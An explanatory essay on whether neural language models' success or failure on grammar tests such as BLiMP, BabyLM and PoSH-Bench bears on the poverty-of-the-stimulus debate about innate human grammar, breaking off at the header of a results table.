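# What a neural model's success or failure shows: the existence-proof argument and its reliance on valid tests

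## The argument and the dispute it comes from

The existence-proof argument uses the performance of an artificial neural network to support a claim about human learning. An existence proof shows that something is possible by producing one example of it. Here the example is a network that passes a test of some piece of human knowledge, usually a rule of grammar, without any help that people lack. If such a network can acquire the knowledge, then learning it doesn't require anything the network lacked. A network's failure is much weaker evidence, because the problem may be specific to that network.

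Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, concluded that "positive results from model learners are more meaningful than negative results." Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, identified the reasoning behind this claim as an existence proof and objected that it "requires faith in the evaluation." A model's success is not evidence about grammar if the model can pass the test in some way unrelated to grammar.

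### How a language model passes or fails

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, combines the results and passes them through a simple curve. The output of each layer feeds the next. The weights are learned through training rather than set by hand. Linzen and Baroni (2021) explain in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* that training starts from random weights, compares the network's output on each example with the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to narrow the gap next time.

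A neural language model is a network that learns in this way to predict words in text. Given "The children went outside to", it assigns each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training raises the probability of the word that follows in the text, "play". No one marks the nouns and verbs or corrects the model's grammar, because the text supplies the right answers.

A model that predicts the next word can also give any whole sentence a probability. It takes the probability of the first word, multiplies it by the probability of the second word given the first, and carries on to the end. For a sentence W of n words:

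P(W) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

For example, if the three words of a short sentence have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 in their places, the sentence has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01. Each further word multiplies the result by another number below one, so a long sentence gets a low probability even if it is well formed. Sentences with rare words or odd content also get low probabilities.

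For this reason, a sentence's probability alone is a poor guide to whether it is grammatical. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, worked out how grammar, meaning and probability should be related and tested their predictions on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Probability did poorly at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when the sentences were not paired. Comparing two sentences that mean nearly the same thing is more informative, because meaning then affects both probabilities in the same direction and the difference between them depends more on form.

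Researchers therefore test models on minimal pairs: two sentences that differ in one respect, one acceptable and one not. Warstadt and Bowman give this example from BLiMP, a large English collection of such pairs:

- Acceptable: These casseroles disgust Kayla.
- Unacceptable: These casseroles disgusts Kayla.

The model passes if it gives the first sentence a higher probability, by any margin, and fails otherwise. A full test contains many pairs, and the model's score is the percentage it gets right, so guessing would score about 50%. Passing a test meant to require some target knowledge (here, that verbs agree with their subjects) is a positive result, and failing it is a negative result.

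### The poverty of the stimulus

Most of this work concerns grammar because of an argument that the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced more than fifty years ago. According to the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, the language children hear is too thin to explain what they come to know, so some of that knowledge must be innate. The standard illustration is the English yes/no question. Take the statement "The man who is hungry is ordering dinner." It contains "is" twice, and to turn it into a question a speaker has to put one of the two at the front. Reali and Christiansen, in *Reappraising Poverty of Stimulus Argument*, an early conference paper, set out the two outcomes:

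- Acceptable: Is the man who is hungry ordering dinner?
- Unacceptable: Is the man who hungry is ordering dinner?

A child might settle on either of two rules. One is to move the first "is" in the string of words. The other is to move the "is" of the main clause, which requires treating "the man who is hungry" as a single unit, the subject, and ignoring any "is" inside it. Both rules turn a short sentence such as "The man is hungry" into "Is the man hungry?" They give different results only when the subject contains its own auxiliary (a helping verb such as "is", "can" or "will").

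Children seldom hear questions like that. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that such questions make up under 0.1% of the sentences in speech to children, and their own count was 0.22%. Julie Anne Legate and Charles Yang made the lower estimate in 2002, and Charles Yang later joined the critics of Warstadt and Bowman. Yet Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama's 1987 tests of children between the ages of three and six supported Chomsky's claim that children do not produce the unacceptable kind of question.

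Some researchers dispute that the evidence is so scarce. The linguist Geoffrey Sampson pointed out that any sentence in which another auxiliary comes before the main one is evidence against the move-the-first rule, including everyday remarks such as "While you're sleeping, shall I make the breakfast?" On that wider definition, Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz estimated that such sentences make up about one percent of a typical collection of text or speech. Their critics replied that many of their examples came from newspaper prose, which is not what small children hear.

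Even if the input is as limited as Chomsky held, the argument needs a further step to reach innate grammar. In Yang and colleagues' reconstruction, the input is consistent with most of the rival generalizations, yet children reach the right one, and it is hard to see how a general-purpose learning procedure could do the same. They conclude that children must bring biases specific to language. In Lan et al.'s (2024) version, if people systematically arrive at the knowledge from their data and "linguistically-neutral learners" do not, then people are not linguistically neutral. Reali and Christiansen state the crucial premise more strongly, as the claim that no learner can acquire the grammar from the input alone.

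A single counterexample disproves a claim about all learners. A neural network is a learner, and an ordinary one starts with no rule about subjects or main clauses. If it learned to tell the good question from the bad one using input no richer than a child's, the premise would be false, at least for this rule.

### From Lewis and Elman to Warstadt and Bowman

Lewis and Elman (2001), in *A Connectionist Investigation of Linguistic Arguments from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, tried to produce that counterexample. They sought "a proof that the correct form of aux-questions is learnable" from data that children uncontroversially have. They used a simple recurrent network, which reads one word at a time, keeps a copy of its previous internal state as a memory, and predicts the next word. They trained it on three successive sets of 50,000 sentences from a small artificial grammar. They matched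 the mix of sentence types and the frequency of relative clauses, such as "who is smoking", to recordings of speech to twelve young children. Relative clauses appeared elsewhere in the training sentences but never inside the subject of a question.

So the network had never been trained on anything like "Is the boy who is smoking crazy?" After training, it still predicted an auxiliary after "Is the boy who", and its error was large when the next word was "smoking", as in the unacceptable version. However, it wrongly predicted a second auxiliary after "Is the boy who is smoking", a mistake that Lewis and Elman note children also make.

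An obvious limit of the experiment is that its artificial sentences had the statistical profile of speech to children but little of its variety. Linzen (2019) pointed out a less obvious limit in *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?*. Even a bigram model, which predicts each word from only the word before it and so cannot represent a main clause, favours the acceptable question because "who is" is a common sequence and "who crying" is not.

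Kam et al. (2008) spelled out the inference behind this line of research while examining that bigram result. Infants are sensitive to statistical patterns in what they hear, so if a very simple statistical learner can learn a grammatical pattern without innate grammar, it would be implausible that children cannot. The inference assumes that the child is at least as well equipped as the program.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, changed the task by having networks produce the question themselves, turning "My walrus can giggle" into "Can my walrus giggle?" They left out of the training data every statement on which the two rules disagree, such as "My walrus that will eat can giggle." Some of the networks moved the main clause's auxiliary when first given such statements. In Linzen's cautious reading, the networks did better than one would expect if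 an innate constraint were absolutely necessary, but their questions differed from children's in other ways, and the small fragment of English they learned from may have offered more clues to structure than real speech to children does.

Linzen also described a wider programme of using networks trained on realistic text to check what can be learned from the input. Linguists had often proposed innate constraints because the evidence in the input looked insufficient, but intuitions about what is learnable may be unreliable. Linzen added that the check requires test sentences that cannot be solved from local word patterns alone, and that researchers should at least run a model incapable of syntax on the same test. He thus published the worry about trusting the evaluation three years before the sentence that Vázquez Martínez and colleagues attacked.

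Warstadt and Bowman added a general method, in which researchers remove one supposed advantage at a time and see whether the model still learns. They also gave a practical reason for trusting successes more than failures. It is far easier to build a model that has less than a child has than one that has everything a child has.

### Three premises and a conclusion

Written out, the existence proof has three premises:

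1. The model had no advantage over a human learner.
2. The model passed the test.
3. Passing the test requires the target knowledge.

Conclusion: a learner can acquire the target knowledge without what the model lacked.

An advantage is any built-in bias, or any feature of the input, that makes the learner more likely to acquire the target knowledge. Premises 2 and 3 together establish that the model has the knowledge, and premise 1 extends this result to people. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues present the existence proof as showing that at least one model has human-like linguistic knowledge, which needs only premises 2 and 3. Warstadt and Bowman want to establish a further claim about what is learnable, which needs all three.

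A sound success would show that a particular innate principle of grammar that the model lacked is unnecessary, but not that grammar can be learned from the data alone. As Linzen and Baroni explain, any finite set of sentences is consistent with infinitely many generalizations, so a learner with no biases would never settle on one. Networks have biases that come from their design and their starting weights, though not the ones linguists usually propose.

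Premise 1 is false of most well-known language models, which train on far more words than any child hears. Whether a model satisfies premise 2 depends on the pass mark researchers choose, as recent work shows. Yang and colleagues trained models on 10 million words or more, a quantity within the range of a young child's experience, and tested them on question formation and three other classic cases. They looked for performance above chance and for learning curves like those of children. The models performed above chance but learned less efficiently than children do. Yang and colleagues took the above-chance performance as evidence against the claim that innate syntax is the only possible route. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) sets the pass mark near 90%, roughly the human score on BLiMP. One of the same models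 fails by that standard, with 65% after 10 million words, and the paper concludes that current models neither refute nor vindicate the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. The stricter mark better suits the conclusion of the existence-proof argument, since the question is how people acquire the command of grammar they actually have. A score somewhat above chance shows only that the input contains usable evidence.

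The 2023 dispute was about premise 3. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues list three ways it could fail: a model may be able to succeed at the task in an unrecognized way that is not human-like, the task may not reflect how children acquire language, or it may not test a relevant structural property of language. In any of these cases, they write, a positive result is "inconclusive at best". They also doubt, more generally, that behaving like a human system makes a model equivalent to one.

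Two of the four, Vázquez Martínez and Yang, have since pressed the point about children in *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (2026). They observe that young children cannot give reliable judgments about sentences, so there is no child's score on a minimal-pair test to compare with a model's. Instead, they use recorded conversations between mothers and two-year-olds, and have a model choose between "the" and "a" wherever the child used one of them. They then ask whether the model combines the two words freely with different nouns, and whether it switches between them from one speaker's turn to the next about as often as people do. The children met both standards. Of 45 models, only two did, and both had far more language to learn from than any two-year-old. The models with input comparable to a child's, which come closest to satisfying premise 1, therefore fail premise 2 on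 this test.

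## How a model's success is carried over to humans

Premise 1 lets us draw a conclusion about people from a model's success. Warstadt and Bowman use ablation, removing one supposed advantage at a time, to work out when this premise holds.

### The toy example

Warstadt and Bowman describe every learner by its learning scenario, which combines its inductive bias and its learning environment. Inductive bias is a tendency to prefer some generalizations over others that fit the same data. In a network, it comes from the architecture (the way the units connect), the learning algorithm, and the settings that researchers choose before training. The environment covers how much language the learner receives, from what sources, in what order, and whether as text, sound or images.

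The toy experiment concerns the sentence "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives." The verb "lives" is in a clause three levels below the main one.

- The target knowledge, T, is the ability to spot agreement errors in verbs at that depth, such as "where the girl live".
- The advantage under test, A, is direct exposure to triply embedded clauses like this one.
- The assumed human scenario, S_H, is a set of assumptions about how people learn. Here people have grounding, meaning that they hear language while seeing and acting in the world it describes. They lack a hierarchical bias, which would be an inborn preference for rules about phrases and clauses over rules about word order.

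Researchers delete every triply embedded clause from the training text, train a model on the rest, and test it for T.

Suppose the model learns from text alone, has no hierarchical bias, and passes the test. People in the assumed scenario have everything the model had, plus grounding. If grounding can only help, people don't need to hear triply embedded clauses to judge them. The result would not carry over if the model had a hierarchical bias, because the bias might have made up for the missing sentences, and people in this scenario lack it.

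Now suppose that the same text-only model fails. Triply embedded clauses may be necessary, but the model's lack of grounding could also explain the failure. A child who sees one girl or several while hearing the verb may get extra help in learning what singular and plural forms mean. To attribute the failure to the missing sentences, researchers would need to test a model that had grounding but still lacked those sentences.

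The assumption that people lack a hierarchical bias may be wrong, as Warstadt and Bowman acknowledge. That would not weaken the inference from a model's success, because people with the bias would have an even greater advantage over the model.

The model also doesn't have to match a person in every respect. Warstadt and Bowman imagine a simulation of a human that is perfect except that it uses a bigram model to judge any sentence placed between two special tags. Every result carries over to humans as long as the test contains no such tags. Other differences make a success more convincing. Suppose researchers want to know whether people need at least 50 examples of an irregular plural to learn that it is plural. They cut the examples to fewer than 50, but the training text accidentally contains far too many agreement errors with those nouns. A model that succeeds anyway has done so under worse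 conditions than people face, but if it fails, researchers can't tell whether the missing examples or the errors caused the failure.

### The symmetric case

The same reasoning can support conclusions from a model's failure. Suppose researchers gave a model grounding, a hierarchical bias and every other advantage people might have, and withheld only the triply embedded clauses. If the model still failed, those advantages would not be enough on their own, and people would need to hear such clauses too.

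The two inferences can be set side by side. Let M be the set of advantages the model has and H the set people have:

- If M is contained in H and the model succeeds, then H is enough for learning T.
- If M contains H and the model fails, then H is not enough for learning T.

Both depend on the assumption that adding an advantage never turns a success into a failure. Given that assumption, neither kind of result is logically stronger than the other. Warstadt and Bowman's preference for positive results therefore rests entirely on their practical claim that a model is easier to impoverish than to equip fully. They support it with a rough list of what each side has:

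| | Human advantages | Model advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | Sensorimotor stimuli (sights, sounds, touch and movement); interaction with other agents; interaction with the environment; prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech) | Quantity of text; text domain (edited writing); punctuation |
| Innate | Number of parameters (adjustable connections); domain-general bias; language-specific bias (?) | Numerical precision; working memory capacity |

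The question mark is theirs, since whether people have a language-specific bias is the matter in dispute.

The practical claim is convincing for the learning environment. A researcher can train a model on less text, or replace edited prose with transcribed speech, but nobody can give it a childhood of conversation, play and physical experience. The claim is weaker for innate advantages. Warstadt and Bowman concede that researchers have very little control over a model's inductive bias, and that comparing it with a human's would require knowledge of human biases that no one has.

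Taking advantages away from a model also has a drawback, because a very weak model will probably fail, and its failure will show little. In *What Neural Networks Can Teach Us About Language Acquisition*, a talk on the same argument, Warstadt (2022) recommended reducing the advantages that models have over people, to make a success more relevant, and supplying advantages that people already have, such as images or conversation, to make a success more likely. The ideal learner would have as many advantages as possible without having more than a human.

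A model's success is easier to carry over to humans than its failure, so in the debate about innateness the method can support empiricists more easily than nativists. Empiricists hold that the environment and general-purpose learning are enough for people to acquire language, while nativists hold that people are born with substantial biases or knowledge specific to language. To support nativists, researchers would need a model that fails despite having no significant disadvantage compared with humans.

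### An ablation on real text

Warstadt (2022), in *Artificial Neural Networks as Models of Human Language Acquisition*, applied the procedure to English yes/no questions. He removed the advantage of direct evidence about which auxiliary moves to the front when a sentence has more than one. His filter used an automatic parser to find and remove sentences that had a question mark or an auxiliary before its subject, and that also contained a second auxiliary or an embedded clause. He estimated that it caught 99% of the direct evidence, but only 51% of the sentences it caught were direct evidence. He replaced the deleted text with more filtered text from the same kinds of source, to keep the filtered and unfiltered collections about the same size, and trained models on both.

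A good ablation removes one thing and leaves the rest unchanged, so Warstadt checked the models on BLiMP, where filtering had no noticeable effect in any of the twelve categories. He then tested them on questions. For models trained on a billion words, he took the best of three in each condition, choosing by BLiMP score to avoid favouring models that happened to be good at questions. These nearly always scored above chance on questions where only the main-clause rule gives the right answer, and filtering made no clear difference. On average, however, filtering lowered the scores of models trained on written text.

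Some direct evidence slipped through the filter, in roughly one sentence out of 100,000. A model trained on a billion words may have been trained on about 1,000 such sentences. Warstadt argued that these leaks could not explain the success. If they did, unfiltered models trained on 10 million words should also have rejected the wrong rule, because their data contained about as many such sentences. But they did no better than filtered models of the same size.

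The larger problem is that the models clearly succeeded only with a billion words, far more than any child hears. The extra data gave them an advantage people don't have, even though they lacked the one under test. It is also unclear whether the best model's success can be reproduced, which Warstadt listed as an open question in his talk. One good run shows that a learner of this kind can find the rule, but English-speaking children find it reliably.

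Success after an ablation also does not show what the model learned from. Warstadt attributes it to indirect evidence, meaning other sentences that reveal the same structure. In "The man who saw the cats is here", for example, the verb agrees with "man" even though "cats" is closer. Several filtering studies are consistent with this. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes an experiment by Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald, who removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from the training text. Models still learned the pattern, helped by related constructions that remained. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) applied filtering to a wide range of BLiMP constructions and tested both transformers, the design behind most current language models, and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. Both lost relatively little accuracy when the relevant constructions were missing.

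*Under the Influence* also summarizes a contrary result from an experiment that added evidence instead of deleting it. The experimenters inserted made-up words into the training text, and models learned from direct examples but failed to generalize from indirect ones. Made-up words may be a harder case, since the model knows nothing else about them. Still, success after filtering one construction doesn't guarantee that indirect evidence will be enough for another.

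Designing a filter also means deciding what counts as direct evidence. Yang and colleagues filtered for question formation and for reflexives, words such as "himself" that must refer back to the right noun. For reflexives, they removed every sentence in which at least two nouns or pronouns came before the reflexive, 0.067% of their corpus. They preferred to delete some harmless sentences rather than leave in any that gave the model direct evidence. This is the safer error for an existence proof, because deleting too much normally makes the model's task harder.

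### Whether an advantage can only help

The inference from a model's success to humans assumes that extra advantages never make learning worse. Warstadt and Bowman state this assumption explicitly for grounding. If grounding hindered learning, a text-only model would be free of a distraction that children face, and its success might not carry over to them.

Some of the evidence Warstadt and Bowman review fits poorly with the assumption that grounding helps people learn grammar. A text-trained language model that was trained further on pictures with text did consistently worse on linguistic tests than the original. Models trained on text and images from the start did not significantly outperform models trained on the text alone. Warstadt and Bowman reasonably suspect that the fault lies with the models and their data, which consisted mostly of image captions. Captions contain no conversation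 and a narrow range of sentence types. But the benefit of grounding to people is still an assumption in the argument.

Working memory, which the table lists as an advantage of models, is a clearer case. A transformer has exact access to every word in its context window (the text it can process at once), while people forget the exact wording of a sentence almost as soon as they hear it. Yet cognitive scientists have long suspected that this limit helps children learn. In 1993 Jeffrey Elman reported that a recurrent network learned a toy grammar better when he restricted its memory early in training and then gradually relaxed the restriction.

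Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, tested the idea on transformers. They trained small models, with 13.69 million adjustable weights each, on 10 million words of mostly transcribed speech and text suitable for children. A transformer predicts the next word by giving each earlier word a certain amount of weight, called attention. Thamma and Heilbron multiplied each attention weight by a retention value B between 0 and 1, which depended on how far back the word was:

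B(d) = 1 if d < E

B(d) = 1 − ((d − E + 1) / (n − E))^(1/(eα)) if E ≤ d < n

Here d is the distance back in tokens (words or pieces of words), and n is the length of the context window. E is the size of a buffer in which memory stays perfect, α controls how steeply memory fades after that, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Retention falls to zero at the far end of the window.

The main comparisons used ten models per condition. Each forgetful model was paired with a perfect-memory model that started from the same random weights and was trained on the same text in the same order, so the two differed only in memory.

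When forgetting began immediately, the models' loss, a measure of error in predicting unseen text, rose by 0.0073. These models made many spelling mistakes, which suggested that they were losing track of words they had only half written. Thamma and Heilbron therefore added the buffer, modelled on the brief sensory memory in which people hold the last few words they heard. Loss was 0.0059 lower than with perfect memory when the buffer held 5 tokens, and 0.0135 lower when it held 10. The 10-token version also scored 1.04 percentage points higher on BLiMP. When they repeated the training with 100 million words, the gain was 2.30 points. The improvement came mainly from phenomena that depend on fairly local context, such as subject-verb agreement, and no category got significantly worse.

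These effects are small. The change in loss is about the size of the ordinary variation between training runs, and it is visible only because of the paired design. Thamma and Heilbron also introduced the buffer after seeing plain forgetting fail, although the BLiMP results and the larger training set came later. They expect the benefit to shrink with billions of words of training, because a model with that much text can learn from it that most grammatical relations are local. The forgetful models were also worse at predicting how long people spend reading each word, even though their memory was more like a human's.

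Even so, the experiment shows that good memory can't simply be counted as an advantage. Warstadt and Bowman define an advantage as whatever makes success more likely, and here perfect memory made success slightly less likely than buffered forgetting did. The kind of memory limit also mattered, since forgetting without the buffer was harmful.

If perfect recall is a slight handicap, an ordinary transformer that succeeds has done so despite it, so the existence proof still holds. The proof is at risk when a researcher restricts a model to make the comparison with humans fair and accidentally improves its learning. A restriction that people share, such as fading memory, is harmless because they benefit from it too, but one they don't share could give the model an advantage that no child has. A sensible precaution is to train an unrestricted version of every restricted model, as Thamma and Heilbron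 did. An accidental gain of one or two points could decide a close result, but it would not overturn a success by a wide margin.

### Biases of the network's own

Warstadt and Bowman recognize that a restriction can help when it is part of the learner's inductive bias. A learner that can represent fewer grammars has an advantage if the ones it cannot represent are wrong. They cite a program by Amy Perfors and colleagues that chooses among a few kinds of formal grammar. The program cannot consider most of the hypotheses open to a neural network, and this makes English syntax easier for it to learn. Nativists believe that children are helped by the same kind of restriction.

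Ordinary networks might have helpful restrictions too. Baroni (2022), in *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing*, objects to researchers who treat networks as blank slates and cite their successes against innateness. He writes that modern networks have elaborate built-in structure, though the blank-slate view may have been defensible for the simple networks of the 1980s. For example, an LSTM reads one word at a time and carries information forward, whereas a transformer takes in the whole input at once. Baroni proposes treating an untrained architecture as a theory of which grammars are possible, and the trained network as a grammar of one language.

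His main evidence is an experiment in Kharitonov and Chaabouni's *What they do when in doubt* (2020), which trained networks on only four examples. In the version Baroni presents, the input "aabaa" goes with the output "b", "bbabb" with "a", "aaaaa" with "a" and "bbbbb" with "b". A network could learn to output the middle symbol, which treats the input as a nested structure, or the third symbol, which is a rule about linear order. Testing the network on longer and shorter inputs shows which rule it has learned. In "aaabaaa", for example, the middle symbol is "b" and the third is "a".

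The examples fit both rules equally well, so any consistent preference must come from the network. Transformers followed the middle-symbol rule perfectly in 69% of runs. Convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring positions, followed the linear rule in 100%. Baroni also says that LSTMs without attention strongly prefer the linear rule, but in Kharitonov and Chaabouni's own results they lean towards the middle-symbol rule. His point still holds, because the same four examples led different designs to different rules.

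*No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) takes the objection further. Companies and laboratories have tried huge numbers of models and kept those that performed best, often on tests of language. Today's architectures are therefore products of a selection process somewhat like evolution, which has given them biases that suit language. The paper concludes that their success can no longer count as evidence against nativism. A fair test would draw learners at random from those with no specific bias for language and check whether they learn as people do from the same input. The paper reports that there is no known attempt to do this.

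Warstadt and Bowman had already answered part of this objection. Every learner has biases. A model meant to show that a particular bias is unnecessary must lack that bias, but it may have others, provided they help it no more than people's own biases help them. A carefully chosen learner is still an example of a learner, so on this view selection is a problem only if it has built in the disputed bias or some other helpful bias that people lack.

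The evidence on the hierarchical bias is mixed. Kharitonov and Chaabouni's transformers leaned towards the structural rule after four examples, which is a problem for any attempt to use a transformer to show that such a bias is unnecessary. But Warstadt and Bowman cite experiments in which neither recurrent networks nor transformers settled on a consistent structural rule for forming questions when they had no prior training on language. Kharitonov and Chaabouni's structural rule involved finding the middle of a string of letters, which may have little to do with finding the main clause of a sentence.

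The training task matters too. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, describe a follow-up to McCoy and colleagues' work on turning statements into questions. The follow-up used the same training data with a more realistic training objective, and the models did learn the structural rule. Anyone arguing about what a model lacked therefore has to consider how it was trained as well as its architecture.

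It is harder to use a model against the broader claim that people have some language-specific bias or other. Warstadt and Bowman doubt that "language-specific" is even a precise notion, since people also use hierarchical structure in music and in sorting things into categories. They do offer a way to measure how well a learner's biases suit a target:

innate advantage of learner L = the sum of P(e) over every environment e from which L reaches an acceptable grammar

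P(e) is the probability that a learner meets that environment. If ten samples of English were equally likely and a learner reached an acceptable grammar from seven of them, its innate advantage would be 0.7. Comparing two learners requires using the same probabilities for both.

Measuring this in a network would mean training it many times on different samples. Measuring it in people would require knowing how children generalize in the ablated environment, and researchers who knew that would hardly need the model. Warstadt and Bowman instead judge that an infant is more likely than an untrained network to favour the generalizations that human languages use. This is plausible, but strict nativists are the most likely to agree with it, and it does not show that the network has no helpful bias of its own.

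A recent dispute over "impossible languages" bears on that judgment. These are artificial languages that break patterns thought to hold in all human ones, for example by reversing part of each sentence. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) reports that language models learn several of them easily, and concludes that the models lack human-like innate biases. Futrell and Mahowald reply that in one major study, which they co-wrote, models found every impossible variant harder to learn than English. They attribute this to biases that fit the structure of language, such as a preference for relations between nearby words. They see these biases as soft preferences that may also help with many tasks besides language. In their view, the models are evidence only against the idea that the biases needed to learn language must be absolute and specific to it.

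If models lack the human biases, as the critics claim, they are poor replicas of people but well suited to an existence proof that those biases are unnecessary. If models instead have biases suited to language, as Futrell and Mahowald claim, a model's success carries over to humans only if people have biases at least as helpful.

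## Success with a child's amount of language

Models can also gain an advantage over people from the text they train on. The most obvious one is quantity.

### How much language children hear

Warstadt and Bowman rely on two studies of American children. Betty Hart and Todd Risley counted all speech in the home, including speech not addressed to the child, and arrived at 3 to 11 million words a year. Jill Gilkerson and colleagues later used day-long recordings, and their averages were about 2 to 7 million. For the first five years of life, Yang and colleagues give ranges of 15 to 55 million words based on the first study and 10 to 35 million based on the second. A third estimate, by Michael Frank, is 6 to 60 million.

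GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained on about 200 billion words. A child who hears 10 million words a year would need 20,000 years to hear that many. Llama 2, released in 2023, was trained on far more text, 2 trillion tokens.

The fluency of such models shows that a network can learn a great deal of grammar from enough text. Nativists can accept this because their argument is about evidence that children rarely hear. For reflexives such as "himself", the sentences that Yang and colleagues removed as possible direct evidence made up only 0.067% of their training text. Ten million words of that text contain about 1.4 million sentences, so at this rate a young child would hear at most about 900 useful examples. A corpus of 2 trillion words would contain nearly 200 million. A large model may have learned the rule from those examples, so its success would not show that 900 are enough.

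### The BabyLM Challenge

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual competition, held since 2023, that is intended to remove this advantage. Models may train on at most 100 million words in the Strict track and 10 million in the Strict-Small track. The organizers set the larger limit by rounding up from their estimate that a child hears 24 to 84 million words by the age of 12. The smaller limit corresponds to a child's first two to five years.

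The organizers supplied the text for the first edition. About 56% of it was transcribed or scripted speech, including film subtitles, which made up 31% of the total. Only 5% came from CHILDES, a database of recorded conversations with children. The organizers had fewer than 10 million words of transcribed child-directed speech, and they pointed out that children also learn from speech they overhear.

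The best model in the Strict track scored 86% on BLiMP, and the track's overall winner scored 85%, compared with 84% for Llama 2. The best Strict-Small model scored 80%. Warstadt and colleagues put the top entry only about three points below human performance.

These scores suggest that a child's quantity of text is nearly enough, at least for the grammar in BLiMP. But a limit on words doesn't make the rest of the training like a child's. In an audit published in September 2026, Bazin and colleagues examined what winning models had trained on. From the second edition onwards, entrants could bring their own text as long as they kept to the word limit, and the winners' training text varied widely:

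| Winning entry | Transcribed speech | Child-directed speech |
|---|---|---|
| Second edition, both tracks | about 19% | about 10% |
| Third edition, 10 million words | 58% | 0% |
| Third edition, 100 million words | 58% | 29% |

Even the figures for the first edition are uncertain, since the audit lists 11% child-directed speech while the organizers list 5%. Bazin and colleagues found no agreement on how much of a realistic corpus should be speech, how much of that speech should be addressed to children, or how much written text to include. They doubt that a child learns as much from a sentence heard on television as from one spoken by a parent who is pointing at the thing described.

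In their audit, Bazin and colleagues also criticize repeated passes over the same text. The first two editions did not limit the number of passes. The organizers argued in *Call for Papers -- The BabyLM Challenge* (2023) that people remember language they have heard and can keep learning from the memory. Bazin and colleagues object that the organizers did not justify this idea, although Warstadt and colleagues did cite evidence that people replay some experiences in memory. But people soon forget the exact wording, so their replay is unlikely to resemble another pass through a complete transcript.

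After *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) reported a strong relationship between training computation and a model's scores, the challenge limited models to roughly ten passes through their training data, starting with the third edition. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) calls hundreds of repetitions of every sentence implausible for a child. Under the current rules, a model in the Strict track can still process a billion words, counting repeats.

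### Advantages and handicaps in the training text

Training on the same text repeatedly gives a model a limited advantage over a child. A second pass adds no new evidence about grammar, because it contains no new sentences, but it gives the model another chance to learn from evidence that a child hears once. Success after ten passes therefore shows that the text contains enough information, but it is weaker evidence than success after one pass that a child could extract that information.

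Models trained on written text have another advantage, because text marks the boundaries between words and sentences. Children have to find these boundaries in a stream of sound, though the melody and rhythm of speech help them. Warstadt and Bowman report that the best models trained on audio scored 58% on a spoken version of BLiMP, compared with over 79% for models trained on 100 million words of text. The audio models were undeveloped, which probably explains part of that gap.

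Most BabyLM winners also predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, and Bazin and colleagues found that such models outperform those that predict only the next word. A child hears a sentence in order, although she can reconsider the beginning once she has heard the end.

A model trained within a word limit can also benefit indirectly from text beyond that limit. Choshen and colleagues allow models to train on text generated by other language models, which may have trained on any amount of text, provided the generated text counts towards the limit. Yang and colleagues' training data includes TinyStories, a collection of short AI-generated stories, which supplied 1 million of the words in their smallest corpus and 22 million in their largest. Such stories may be a cleaner and more regular sample of English than anything a child hears, because the models that generated them were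 trained on far more English.

Sights, sounds and conversation are usually assumed to help children learn language, and if they do, a model that lacks them is at a disadvantage. Vision cannot be necessary, because blind children learn language without it. It is less clear whether a shortage of child-directed speech is a disadvantage. Children of the Tsimane, a forager-farmer people, hear very little of it, but other studies cited in the audit found that it matters to children learning English and that overheard speech has a limited effect. If child-directed speech does help, a model that succeeds without it has overcome a disadvantage.

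Training models on child-directed speech has shown no consistent benefit. Bazin and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained on 4.3 million words from CHILDES and another trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text both scored 61% on BLiMP. Bazin and colleagues take such results as a sign that models and children learn differently. This difference is a serious objection to using a model as a copy of a child, but not to using it as an existence proof.

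### PoSH-Bench

BLiMP covers a broad range of grammar, much of it common in everyday speech. Yang and colleagues built PoSH-Bench in February 2026 to test four rules that linguists have used in poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments:

- **Question formation.** The main clause's auxiliary moves to the front, as in "Will the man who did read the book leave?"
- **Islands.** Some phrases block a question word from linking to a position inside them. "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is acceptable, but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not.
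- **Binding.** A reflexive must refer to a noun that is close enough and in the right structural position. "The boy said the girl likes herself" is acceptable, but "himself" would be wrong there.
- ***Wanna*.** Speakers can shorten "want to" in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?", where "who" is the person laughing.

The benchmark divides these into nine types, with 500 minimal pairs each. Yang and colleagues trained models on 10, 30 and 50 million words to cover the range of estimates for how many words a five-year-old has heard. About three quarters of each corpus was speech. They added a 100-million-word corpus to represent early adolescence, but most of it was written text.

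They removed direct evidence for question formation and binding from only the three smaller corpora. The question filter deleted any question in which a relative clause modified the subject. For each rule, they then inspected 1,000 of the remaining sentences most likely to contain direct evidence. They found none for questions and six for binding, which suggests that about 30 sentences with direct evidence for binding remained among 1.5 million.

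A transformer, an LSTM and a 5-gram model were trained on each corpus. The 5-gram model predicts each word from only the four before it. The transformer and LSTM scores below are averages over three training runs.

| Rule | Learner | 10M words | 30M | 50M | 100M (unfiltered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
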